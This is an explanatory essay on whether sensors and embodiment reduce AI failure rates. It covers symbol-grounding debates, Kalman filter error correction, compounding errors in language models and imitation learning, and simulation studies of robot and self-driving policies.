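# Does Sensor Contact with the Physical World Make AI Systems Fail Less?

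## The claim that contact with the world corrects errors, and the systems that test it

Embodied artificial intelligence is the branch of AI that deals with systems that have sensors and a body, such as robots and self-driving cars. These systems perceive the physical world, act on it and perceive the result. A text-only language model has neither sensors nor a body. It learns from a very large amount of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it answers in text without feedback from a camera, tool or other outside source.

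For decades some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this lack of contact with the world is a basic defect, partly because it lets mistakes go uncorrected. A robot that misjudges its distance from a wall bumps into it, and its sensors register the bump, whereas a text-only model that writes a false sentence about the wall gets no such signal. If they are right, a system with sensors should fail less, because contact with the world keeps correcting its errors.

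Self-driving cars offer a way to test whether contact with the world corrects errors. They carry many sensors and have driven on public roads for years. In the United States, their makers must report certain crashes, and any safety defects, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Any benefit from sensor contact should appear somewhere in those records. But the older arguments about contact with the world were mostly about meaning, so it isn't obvious which part of them crash records can test.

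### From the dictionary to the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad criticized the AI of the day, which consisted largely of programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A person could interpret the symbols as being about horses or the weather, but Harnad called that interpretation "parasitic" on meanings in human heads.

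To illustrate, suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. This is hard, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar because they can draw on a first language and a lifetime of experience. Now suppose the learner has no first language. Every entry leads only to more entries, never to the things the words refer to. The learner lacks grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things in the world they are about.

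Harnad's proposed remedy starts from the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the brain keeps an analog copy of it, which is enough to tell two horses apart. To recognise a horse as a horse, the system also needs a filter, mostly learned from experience, that keeps only the features separating horses from mules and donkeys. Names attach to these filtered categories and can be combined to describe new ones, so a system that can pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

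Two details of this account apply to self-driving cars. Harnad thought that sensor data alone do not supply meaning; the analog copy of an object doesn't mean that object any more than a camera image does. He also criticised colleagues who expected to finish the symbolic program first and add cameras afterwards. He wrote that this plan "radically underestimates the difficulty" of picking out the objects the symbols refer to. Picking out objects is most of what a self-driving car's perception software has to do.

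The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to get rid of the symbolic program. Many robots of the time sensed their surroundings, built an internal description, planned a route through it and only then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead divided the robot into activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to perception and action. One activity might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. The idea became known through the advice to use the world as its own model. A robot built this way looks at a chair again instead of relying on a stored description, which becomes wrong when somebody moves the chair. Brooks reported a series of mobile robots that worked this way, unsupervised, in ordinary offices.

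Of the classic arguments, this one comes closest to being about errors, because it covers both a kind of error, stale information, and a mechanism that removes it. The mechanism helps much less when the robot misinterprets a fresh reading.

Neural language models revived the dictionary argument in a new form. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression in a language and i is a communicative intent, something outside language that a speaker can use e to convey. They define understanding as recovering i from e. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so it has nothing from which to learn how the two are paired.

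Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that in similar-looking exchanges. But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon, the octopus fails to help. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

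In a similar example about programming, they define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They then imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never gets a compiler or an example of what any program does when it runs, so it has access only to the code's form.

The octopus story combines an argument about meaning with a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away. The prediction has held up badly. By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the catapult one, as the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. Some of those models had also learned from human ratings of their answers, which the octopus never received. The retelling doesn't affect the argument about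 meaning, which never depended on the octopus getting caught.

The most recent of these arguments comes from neuroscience. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) focus on the order in which a mind is built. They define a "world model" as a set of hidden states of the environment and a rule for how those states change, both on their own and in response to action. Their example is the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A child has handled and dropped things before learning the word "fragile", and attaches the word to that experience. Robot builders tend to work in the opposite order, adding vision and movement to a language model that has already learned from text. The training is also mostly what Pezzulo and colleagues call passive, meaning that someone other than the learner chose the data.

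They describe in some detail how contact with the world might correct errors. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory systems, which use the copy to cancel the sensations that the movement should produce. The sensations that remain are more likely to come from outside. In the theory of the brain that they favour, an animal continually works to reduce the difference between what it predicted and what it sensed, which an engineer would call an error signal. It does this either by revising its internal model or by acting until the world matches the prediction.

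Part of an animal's model can also exist before contact with the world. Experimenters held a roundworm still and recorded from 109 of its neurons. The activity fell into patterns that correspond to crawling forward, reversing and turning, even though the worm was not moving and had no feedback from its surroundings. Pezzulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the worm's model of its own movements is largely inborn. They also describe the navigation system in mammals as largely preconfigured and then calibrated by action.

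Pezzulo and colleagues are cautious about whether machines need any of this. They write that it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, that active and passive learning may produce similar representations of some domains, such as space, and that engineers may not need many of the biological details. They raise the possibility that future robots that learn among people might communicate more safely and reliably, but offer no error rates to support it.

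### Meaning, knowledge and error

These arguments mix three claims that should be treated separately. The meaning claim is that without contact with the world, a system's internal states and outputs are not about anything. The knowledge claim is that without contact, a system cannot learn certain things about how the world works, such as how hard one can grip a cup. The error claim is that contact makes a system fail less often, because the system gets an error signal from the world when it makes a mistake.

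Harnad uses the thermostat as an example of a device that can be described as following a rule (furnace on below 70 degrees, off above) although the rule appears nowhere inside it. The room's temperature constantly corrects the thermostat, which keeps the house at the right temperature all winter. Yet few people would say that it means anything by switching on, or that it knows anything about heating.

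A system's states can also be grounded without being accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that accuracy is irrelevant to grounding, using the example of prey animals, which may often register a predator where there is none because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator. The animal's alarm state is still about predators, even if it is frequently wrong. Bender and Koller, who disagree with them about nearly everything else here, likewise warn against confusing what a speaker means with what is true, because speakers can be mistaken or lie.

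In everyday driving, avoiding errors depends on more than knowledge. A driver who knows every bend of a road can still crash while looking at a phone. A car that brakes for any large object ahead will avoid some crashes even if it can't tell what the object is.

Crash records are relevant only to the claim that contact with the world corrects errors. Neither an excellent record nor a terrible one would settle the philosophical dispute over whether a driverless car's internal label "pedestrian" means anything.

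### The replies, and what they leave standing

The most developed reply on meaning comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière, who note that researchers use the word "grounding" in at least five senses. A word can connect to its object in the world (referential grounding), to stored sights and movements (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to a conversation partner's use of the same word (communicative), or to facts in a database (epistemic). Only referential grounding takes a learner beyond dictionary definitions, because the other four connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. They think Harnad's own solution has the same gap, since a stored image of a horse is one more representation.

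They illustrate the point with an imaginary brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. Engineers train a network on millions of these recordings, and it learns to predict the next few seconds of a human life. Its words would connect richly to sights, sounds and movements. Yet it would have had no more contact with the world than a text-only model, because both learn from records of people's contact with it.

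On their account, referential grounding requires two things. A state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. The system must also have acquired that state through a history of learning or selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They illustrate the first condition with enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any and learned of it from others who may not have been near it either, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Text written by people who deal with the world can connect a language model to it in the same way.

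To argue that language models meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world, this training gives the model a function whose success or failure also depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they add that attaching a language model to a robot does not change what the model's words refer to, but that recent robot models, whose training links perception, action and success, are a more interesting case.

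Opponents have attacked both conditions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the theory behind the selection condition became credible through its application to animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for saying acceptable things, and that any connection to the world in that process belongs to the human raters. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that most expressions have several possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions can settle which one is correct, and that language models have no such intentions.

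The dispute is unresolved, but the claim about errors does not depend on its outcome. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a text-trained model can refer to uranium and still get its melting point wrong. If Cojocariu is right, no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently strong mastery of language, so a low error rate on such tests proves nothing about meaning. But Cojocariu's point about borrowed contact suggests a practical worry. Where raters cannot recognise the truth, training on their rankings may favour an answer that merely sounds right.

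The exchange weakens the knowledge claim but does not refute it. Text carries a good deal of information about the physical world. In experiments that Coelho Mollo and Millière review, language models did better than chance at locating cities and at telling which countries share a border. GPT-3, a model from 2020, saw a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for colours it had not been shown. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that recordings of sight and movement would hold much more of this kind of information, but they treat the gap as one of degree.

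Brooks's critics largely kept his main idea. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, found the approach promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. *Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, argues that an agent can get feedback from a real environment without a robot body. The environment can be an operating system or a database, where experiments require less money, effort and expertise.

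That reply has become more relevant with time. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that many AI systems now combine a language model with document retrieval, external memory, code execution and sometimes the ability to act in a computer environment. A text-only model asked for a program writes one and stops, but a tool-using model can run the program, receive the error message and try again. This is a closed loop, in which the system's actions change what it receives next, and that in turn changes its next action. The loop contains no physical sensor, yet it supplies what the imaginary Java model lacked. So the complaint that a language model has nothing to correct it and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that small errors compound as a model generates text both apply most directly to text-only models, while many of the systems in use in 2026 also use tools.

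### How a self-driving car works

A self-driving car is a closed-loop system that acts in the physical world. Its sensors differ from company to company, but the main ones are cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record the colour and fine detail the car needs to read traffic lights, signs and lane markings, but they do poorly in glare and darkness, and a single camera doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Repeating this many thousands of times a second produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works better in fog and rain. Some designs, most famously Tesla's, leave out lidar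 and rely mainly on cameras.

Raw readings are only numbers, and perception software turns them into a list of objects with positions and speeds: a cyclist 22 metres ahead, say, moving at 5 metres per second. Combining the readings of several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. The car also works out its own position, often by matching what its sensors pick up against a detailed stored map. (Brooks would have disapproved of the map.)

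Next, the software predicts where each object may go over the following seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a cyclist may carry straight on or swing out around a parked van. The planning step then selects a path and speed that keep the car clear of those possible paths, obey traffic law and take the passenger toward the destination. The control step converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration, measures how far the car has strayed from the planned path and corrects for it. The whole cycle repeats many times a second with new sensor readings. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one large neural network, but that network still has to do the same work, so the steps remain a useful way to ask where an error came from.

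Such a car has sensors, a body and physical consequences for its mistakes, which is all that the common form of the error claim requires. A defender of Pezzulo and colleagues could fairly object that the car is a poor stand-in for an animal, because it has no needs of its own and its training is largely passive, with engineers choosing most of the data. Its performance therefore cannot show whether a machine that grew up like a child would be more reliable.

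An automated driving system (ADS) tests the claim more cleanly than driver assistance does, because no human supervises it from the driver's seat. An ADS does all the driving within set operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which it is approved to run. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses one in its robotaxis. Driver assistance, or Level 2 in the industry's numbering, steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is an example. Because the driver also corrects the system, a good safety record may owe more to the driver than to the sensors, and a crash may mean that the software erred, the driver stopped watching, or both. An ADS can still get some human help, since robotaxi companies employ remote staff who can advise a car when it gets stuck.

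### What counts as a failure

From here on, a failure is a crash, a traffic violation, or a wrong output that someone relied on or that set off a harmful action. Errors that a system corrects in time do not count. For example, a car's software has not failed if it classifies a drifting plastic bag as a solid object but corrects this a fifth of a second later, before the brakes engage. Nor has a language model failed if its first version of a program stops with an error in a test run and the user receives a second version that works. The definition excludes corrected errors because the error claim is about whether feedback catches mistakes before they do damage.

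Crash data also include crashes that the driving system didn't cause, such as when a robotaxi stops at a red light and is hit from behind. Raw counts therefore need interpretation before they can be used to measure the system's errors.

The two technologies' error rates cannot be compared directly because they are measured in different units. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles. At 30 miles an hour a mile takes two minutes, and software that revises its plan ten times a second makes 1,200 plans in that time, so the same record is one crash per 1.2 billion plans. Suppose a language model gets one answer in a hundred wrong and its answers are 500 words long. That is also one wrong answer per 50,000 words. Neither technology has a natural unit, and the choice of unit can make either system look thousands of times better or worse.

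Other differences would remain even with an agreed unit. Most miles are uneventful, and the operator of an ADS decides where and in what weather the cars run, whereas people who write tests for language models often pick questions because they are hard. A wrong answer may never be noticed, while a crash leaves damage and usually a report. One crash can also do more harm than a great many wrong answers, or much less than a single wrong answer about a drug dose.

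Comparisons can test the claim only if they hold the task fixed and vary one thing. Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers on the same roads, a car whose sensors work with the same car when fog or dirt obscures them, or a language model with and without a camera or the ability to run its own code.

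## How sensor feedback corrects an error, and when it cannot

The Kalman filter is a precise version of the idea that measuring the world can correct mistakes. It combines predictions with noisy measurements, and for decades it has helped aircraft, ships and spacecraft track their positions. Self-driving cars use it or its close relatives to track themselves and the objects around them. In one dimension, the arithmetic is easy to do by hand, and it shows which errors sensor feedback removes and which it leaves in place.

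### Predict, measure, correct

Suppose a car on a straight road has to keep track of how far it has travelled. Once a second, the filter takes its previous estimate and adds the distance the car should have covered since then. This gives a prediction. The filter then takes a position fix, for example from satellite navigation, and subtracts the prediction from it. The difference is the error signal. Finally, the filter moves the prediction part of the way toward the fix:

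new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The number K, called the gain, lies between 0 and 1. At K = 0 the measurement has no effect, and at K = 1 the new estimate equals the measurement.

If the car travels at exactly 20 metres per second but its speed reading is 1% too high, then without position fixes its estimated position gets another 0.2 metres ahead of its true position every second. After a minute the estimate is 12 metres ahead, about the length of a bus, and the error keeps growing.

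With a fix every second and K = 0.5, the first fix halves the accumulated error from 0.2 m to 0.1 m. Over the next second the error grows to 0.3 m, and the second fix halves it to 0.15 m. The next two fixes leave errors of 0.175 m and 0.1875 m. The error after each fix approaches 0.2 m, the level at which each fix removes the 0.2 m added since the last one. The fixes never remove the error completely, but they keep it about the same after an hour as after ten seconds.

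A higher gain would shrink this error further, but it would also let more measurement noise into the estimate. If the fixes scatter around the true position with a standard deviation of 1 m, then at K = 1 the estimate also scatters by 1 m. At K = 0.1 the scatter falls to 0.23 m, but the error from the speed reading settles at 1.8 m. At K = 0.5 the scatter is 0.58 m and the steady error is 0.2 m. A Kalman filter calculates the gain as K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the average squared error) that engineers expect in the prediction and R is the variance they expect in the measurement. When the two are equal, K is 0.5.

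The error signal also gives evidence of an error in the speed reading. In a filter that works properly, the differences between measurement and prediction average zero and follow no pattern. Here they consistently average −0.4 m. Engineers can have the filter estimate the speed error as a second unknown and subtract it.

### A sensor that is always wrong by the same amount

The example so far assumed that the fixes were right on average. Suppose instead that every fix is 2 m too far along the road, perhaps because a technician entered the wrong position for the antenna. The estimate then settles 2.2 m too far along, which is the old 0.2 m error plus the sensor's full 2 m bias. Changing the gain K doesn't remove this bias, and a smaller K only makes it build up more slowly in the estimate.

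The difference between measurement and prediction, which the filter uses as its error signal, settles at −0.4 m, the same value as with a good sensor. Both quantities are now 2 m too large, so this bias, the filter's largest error, cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

A sudden bias is easier to detect than a gradual one. If the fixes jump by 2 m between one second and the next, the bias adds 2 m to the first difference, 1 m to the second and half a metre to the third, so software has a few seconds to detect it. A bias that grows by one centimetre per second reaches 2 m in a little over three minutes, but it adds only 2 cm to each difference, far too little to stand out against a metre of scatter.

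A car needs a second source with different faults to detect a constant bias in its satellite receiver, such as a lidar that matches nearby walls against a stored map. If the two positions differ by 2 m, at least one is wrong, though the difference alone doesn't show which.

Perception software can have the equivalent of a bias. Averaging a hundred camera frames reduces random noise, but if the software mistakes the pale side of a truck for sky in every frame, looking again, as Brooks advises, won't correct the error.

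### Why a second sensor helps less than multiplication suggests

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 1% of cases, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both miss in 1% of 1% of cases, or one in 10,000. This is the usual argument for adding sensors.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that makes both sensors miss. Heavy spray from a truck could do this, and so could perception software whose training data for both sensors included nobody in a wheelchair. The shared cause occurs in 0.1% of cases. Each sensor also misses for unrelated reasons in 0.9% of cases, and those misses coincide in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of cases. The total is 0.108%, or about once in 925 cases. The pair therefore misses more than ten times as often as it would if the two sensors' misses were independent, and the shared cause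 accounts for nearly all of the pair's misses.

Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would barely help. All three would miss together about once in 1,000 cases, compared with once in a million if their misses were independent. Engineers gain far more by reducing the proportion of misses that share a cause. If only a hundredth do, two sensors miss together about once in 5,000 cases.

Extra sensors also add false alarms. If two sensors each report a nonexistent pedestrian 1% of the time, a car that brakes for either one will brake for nothing in almost 2% of cases. Designers can require both sensors to agree before the car brakes, but then the car won't brake for a real pedestrian if either sensor misses them.

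### Errors that compound in generated text

LeCun's argument against language models also multiplies probabilities, but there the multiplication makes failure more likely. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a token makes it impossible for the rest of the answer to lead to a correct result. If e is the same for each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

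If the error rate e is 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. At 500 tokens, that falls below 1%, and at 1,000 tokens it is about one in 23,000. Better training lowers e, but accuracy still falls as answers get longer. At e = 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time.

LeCun made the argument in his opening statement at a debate about whether large language models need sensory grounding, according to his posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. In September 2025, he was still telling audiences that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

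The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on two assumptions, that errors are independent of each other and that the model cannot recover from them (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

Both assumptions look wrong. For an answer of 5,000 tokens to be correct nine times in ten, the formula requires an error rate of about one token in 47,000. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a uniform rate is the wrong picture anyway. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, and become easier to predict as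 the text goes on. This suggests a formula with two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key their error rate, and e_non the much lower error rate for all the others. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the other errors are negligible, it is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be correct once in 23,000 times. If a longer answer doesn't need more key decisions, its reliability stops falling with length. But Arbuzov and colleagues drew on other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The formula therefore explains how models could escape exponential decay, but doesn't establish how far they do.

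Models can also correct their own mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the written reasoning of models that work through a problem before answering, and the models often still reached the right answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal states instead of words, and tracked its preferred answer to multiple-choice questions as it worked. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. Accuracy was higher in those cases than in the rest, and about half of the switches ended at the correct answer.

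Retracting errors slows the decay in accuracy but doesn't necessarily end it. Suppose a model errs on 1% of tokens and later repairs nine errors in ten. Lasting errors then occur at 0.1% of tokens, and the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, though ten times more slowly. To stay reliable at any length, the model would have to repair nearly all its errors or stop making consequential decisions after a certain point.

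An error can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to err once their own earlier errors were in their input. Larger models had the same problem, although letting a model think before answering reduced it.

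Whether a model can retract an error without outside help depends on the kind of error. An arithmetic slip contradicts the lines around it, so the text already contains evidence against it. But if training left the model with a wrong melting point for uranium, the text may contain nothing that contradicts it, just as the filter's differences did not reveal the 2 m bias. Generating several answers and taking a majority vote has the same limit. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, because the wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next. When the model lacks a fact, every attempt tends to fail in the same way, so voting helps as little as adding a third sensor with the same weakness as the other two.

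### Errors that compound with the sensors working

Language models learn largely by imitating human-written text. Many robots and driving systems also learn by imitation, from recordings of what an expert saw and did. Theorists worked out how errors compound in such systems years before LeCun's argument, and their analysis covers machines that receive fresh sensor data at every step.

A policy is the learned rule for choosing an action. If a policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step in situations from the expert's recordings, the chance of at least one mistake over T steps is at most Tε. That mistake may take the system somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road. No recording shows what to do there, so in the worst case the system gets every remaining step wrong, which may be almost T steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be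 as high as about T × Tε, or T²ε. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this mismatch between training situations and actual ones covariate shift.

A car that chooses its steering five times a second makes 300 choices a minute. At one mistake per 10,000 choices, it would average 0.03 mistakes a minute if errors were independent, but the bound allows up to 9. Over two minutes, the average for independent errors would double to 0.06, while the bound quadruples to 36.

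Ross and Bagnell proved this bound, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed its effect in practice in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, using images of the game and a human player's steering. The track floats in space, and the kart kept falling off even though the controller received a new image five times a second and so had continuous feedback about where it was. Training on more of the player's laps didn't help, because a good player's laps are nearly all alike and contain few examples of getting back from the edge.

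Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), begins with a policy trained on the expert's recordings. The policy then drives, and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the correct action. The researchers add these examples to the training data, train a new policy and repeat. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In a second game, a policy that had only imitated an expert often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching it. Policies learned to get free when their training data included the situations in which they had got stuck.

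With DAgger, the total loss grows as uTε, where u measures how much loss one wrong action adds if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the total then grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert as it learns.

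The kart's camera images showed the situations it was in, but a person had to supply the right steering. This qualifies the claim that contact with the world corrects errors, because the kart had contact with its simulated world throughout and improved only when someone taught it what to do after a mistake.

### What later theory changed

For more than a decade, the standard argument against plain imitation was that its errors could grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened that argument considerably. The older analysis counted wrong actions, whereas Foster, Block and Misra studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, and considered each demonstration as a whole instead of step by step. If the expert always acts the same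 way in the same situation, and the policy uses one set of parameters throughout the task, the policy's expected shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on that. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert after the researchers put the scores for different lengths on the same scale.

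The proof assumes that the policy can match the expert exactly. It also requires the learner to come close to the expert in a strict statistical sense, which is feasible when the options are discrete, as with words or chess moves. But a steering angle is continuous, and a learner will almost never reproduce it exactly.

For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a much harsher result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. On some tasks, the imitator's error when it acts exceeds its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away by itself, the expert is smooth, and the imitator is smooth and predictable. The proof uses pairs of systems that look alike in the expert's data but need opposite corrections,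 so a response that steadies one destabilises the other.

In a simulation of such a task, every policy that had learned to respond to the system's state eventually produced larger errors than no control or random control, so responding to feedback in the wrong way can be worse than not using it.

This result describes the worst case, and the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it, including more complex policies and demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) studied models that convert continuous actions into a limited set of tokens, as many recent robot models do. The resulting rounding error grows only polynomially (as a fixed power of the task's length) if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

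*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case for training a system on its own mistakes. It drops the assumption that the expert is always right. If the expert errs at random with probability η at each step, a learner that has only recordings of the expert may need a number of recordings that grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^H, where H is the length of the task. For η = 1% and 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 23,000. This is LeCun's arithmetic applied to the expert. A learner that can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with H.

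### Robots and cars that respond badly to what they sense

Experiments with robot arms show that fresh data can even hurt performance. Most current robot policies predict a short sequence of movements and carry out several before using a new image, a practice known as action chunking. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on a set of 90 simulated household tasks, a policy that chose each action from an image several steps old succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for one that used the current image.

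They give two main reasons. The first is that human demonstrators pause at certain moments, for example to make sure they have a grip on a drawer handle, and the current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. The second is that an older image was taken before the robot's latest errors, so it looks more like the training data.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, agree about the pauses but think compounding error matters less. When they gave policies a long enough memory of recent images, the policies that took in new images most frequently performed best. So fresh data may cause trouble because the policies have too little memory, and a better design could make feedback useful again.

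*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested error correction directly in simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and hanging up a tool. Goyal added a small error to one movement and compared what followed with an undisturbed run. When the policy made a new plan from a new observation at every step, the gap between the runs often stopped growing, but it rarely shrank. It clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 of the tested moments per task, and did not at hundreds of others. These results show that policies of this kind don't behave like the Kalman filter, which removes a fixed share of its accumulated error at every step. The counts are not failure rates, because a robot can still succeed by a slightly different path.

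*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for cars. It tested six publicly released driving models on turns at junctions. On a widely used benchmark, a model plans a few seconds of driving from positions that a human driver reached. The four models with scores on this benchmark planned 86–95% of turns successfully. All six models then drove in simulators that generate each new camera image from wherever the model has taken the car, and they completed 36% of the turns on average. Recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the time.

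The cars most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and seldom because of traffic. The researchers also tested two of these models, and one they had trained themselves, by rotating the car 4 degrees at the entrance to junctions. Rotating it to one side made each model fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns it had otherwise completed, while rotating it to the other side caused no failures. The side that caused failures differed between models. When the researchers corrected each plan in failed turns for the car's heading error, about half of those turns succeeded. Several of the same models drifted on straight roads and steered back easily. They received the same kind of images in junctions but didn't respond well enough there.

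Gao and colleagues made their own model by retraining a lane-keeping model that at first completed 19% of the turns on one simulator. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%. Examples from the model's own drives accounted for only part of the gain, since leaving them out lowered the completion rate by 9 percentage points on that simulator and by 14 and 15 on two others. After further training on examples in which the researchers had pushed the car off course, the model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version without that data, but it completed no more turns when driving by itself. All the tests were in simulation and none of the models was a commercial robotaxi system, so the results are weak evidence about Waymo's cars. They do show that a model's plans can look nearly human when it starts from a human driver's position,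 even if it fails to correct a few degrees of its own error.

### What has to go right for feedback to work

Sensor feedback can correct an error only if the error shows in the data and the system recognises it, responds with a better action, and does so in time.

The data may not show an error because a parked van hides a child, or because the sensor has a constant bias. The data may also show an error that the software fails to recognise, as when it labels a pedestrian in the image a shadow. Some systems estimate their own uncertainty for this reason, so that they can slow down or hand over control in unfamiliar situations. But that estimate is also an output of the software and can be wrong too. The driving models in the junctions had the data but lacked a good enough response.

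Sensor feedback can correct an error too late to prevent a collision, a problem specific to machines that move. A car travelling at 20 metres per second might need half a second to process an image and apply the brakes, and then slow by 7 metres per second every second. It would cover 10 m before the brakes act and about 29 m while braking, so if it detected a stopped car 45 m ahead, it would halt with 6 m to spare. If the software first mistook the stopped car for a cloud of exhaust and corrected itself after one second, the car would travel another 20 m before braking. Although the correction was accurate, the car would hit the stopped car at almost 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres an hour.

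A text-only model rarely faces that kind of deadline, because the situation doesn't change while it spends a minute rechecking an argument. Its difficulty is in detecting errors, since many of them leave no evidence in the text it is working on.

### Corrections within a second, a trip or a software release

Feedback works at very different speeds. Within a second, a self-driving car compares its predicted and measured positions, adjusts the steering, and brakes for obstacles. It does this without human help, and early enough to prevent harm if the software responds well. People usually mean this loop when they say that the world corrects a robot.

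Over a trip, a car can collect evidence that no single reading contains. A long run of differences with the same sign reveals a faulty speed reading, and a patch that stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves is probably dirt on the lens. Tesla's degradation detection, for example, is meant to identify when a camera can no longer see well enough. A car that detects a fault can rely more on other sensors, slow down, stop or ask remote staff for advice. A driver-assistance system can also hand control back to the driver, if the driver is paying attention.

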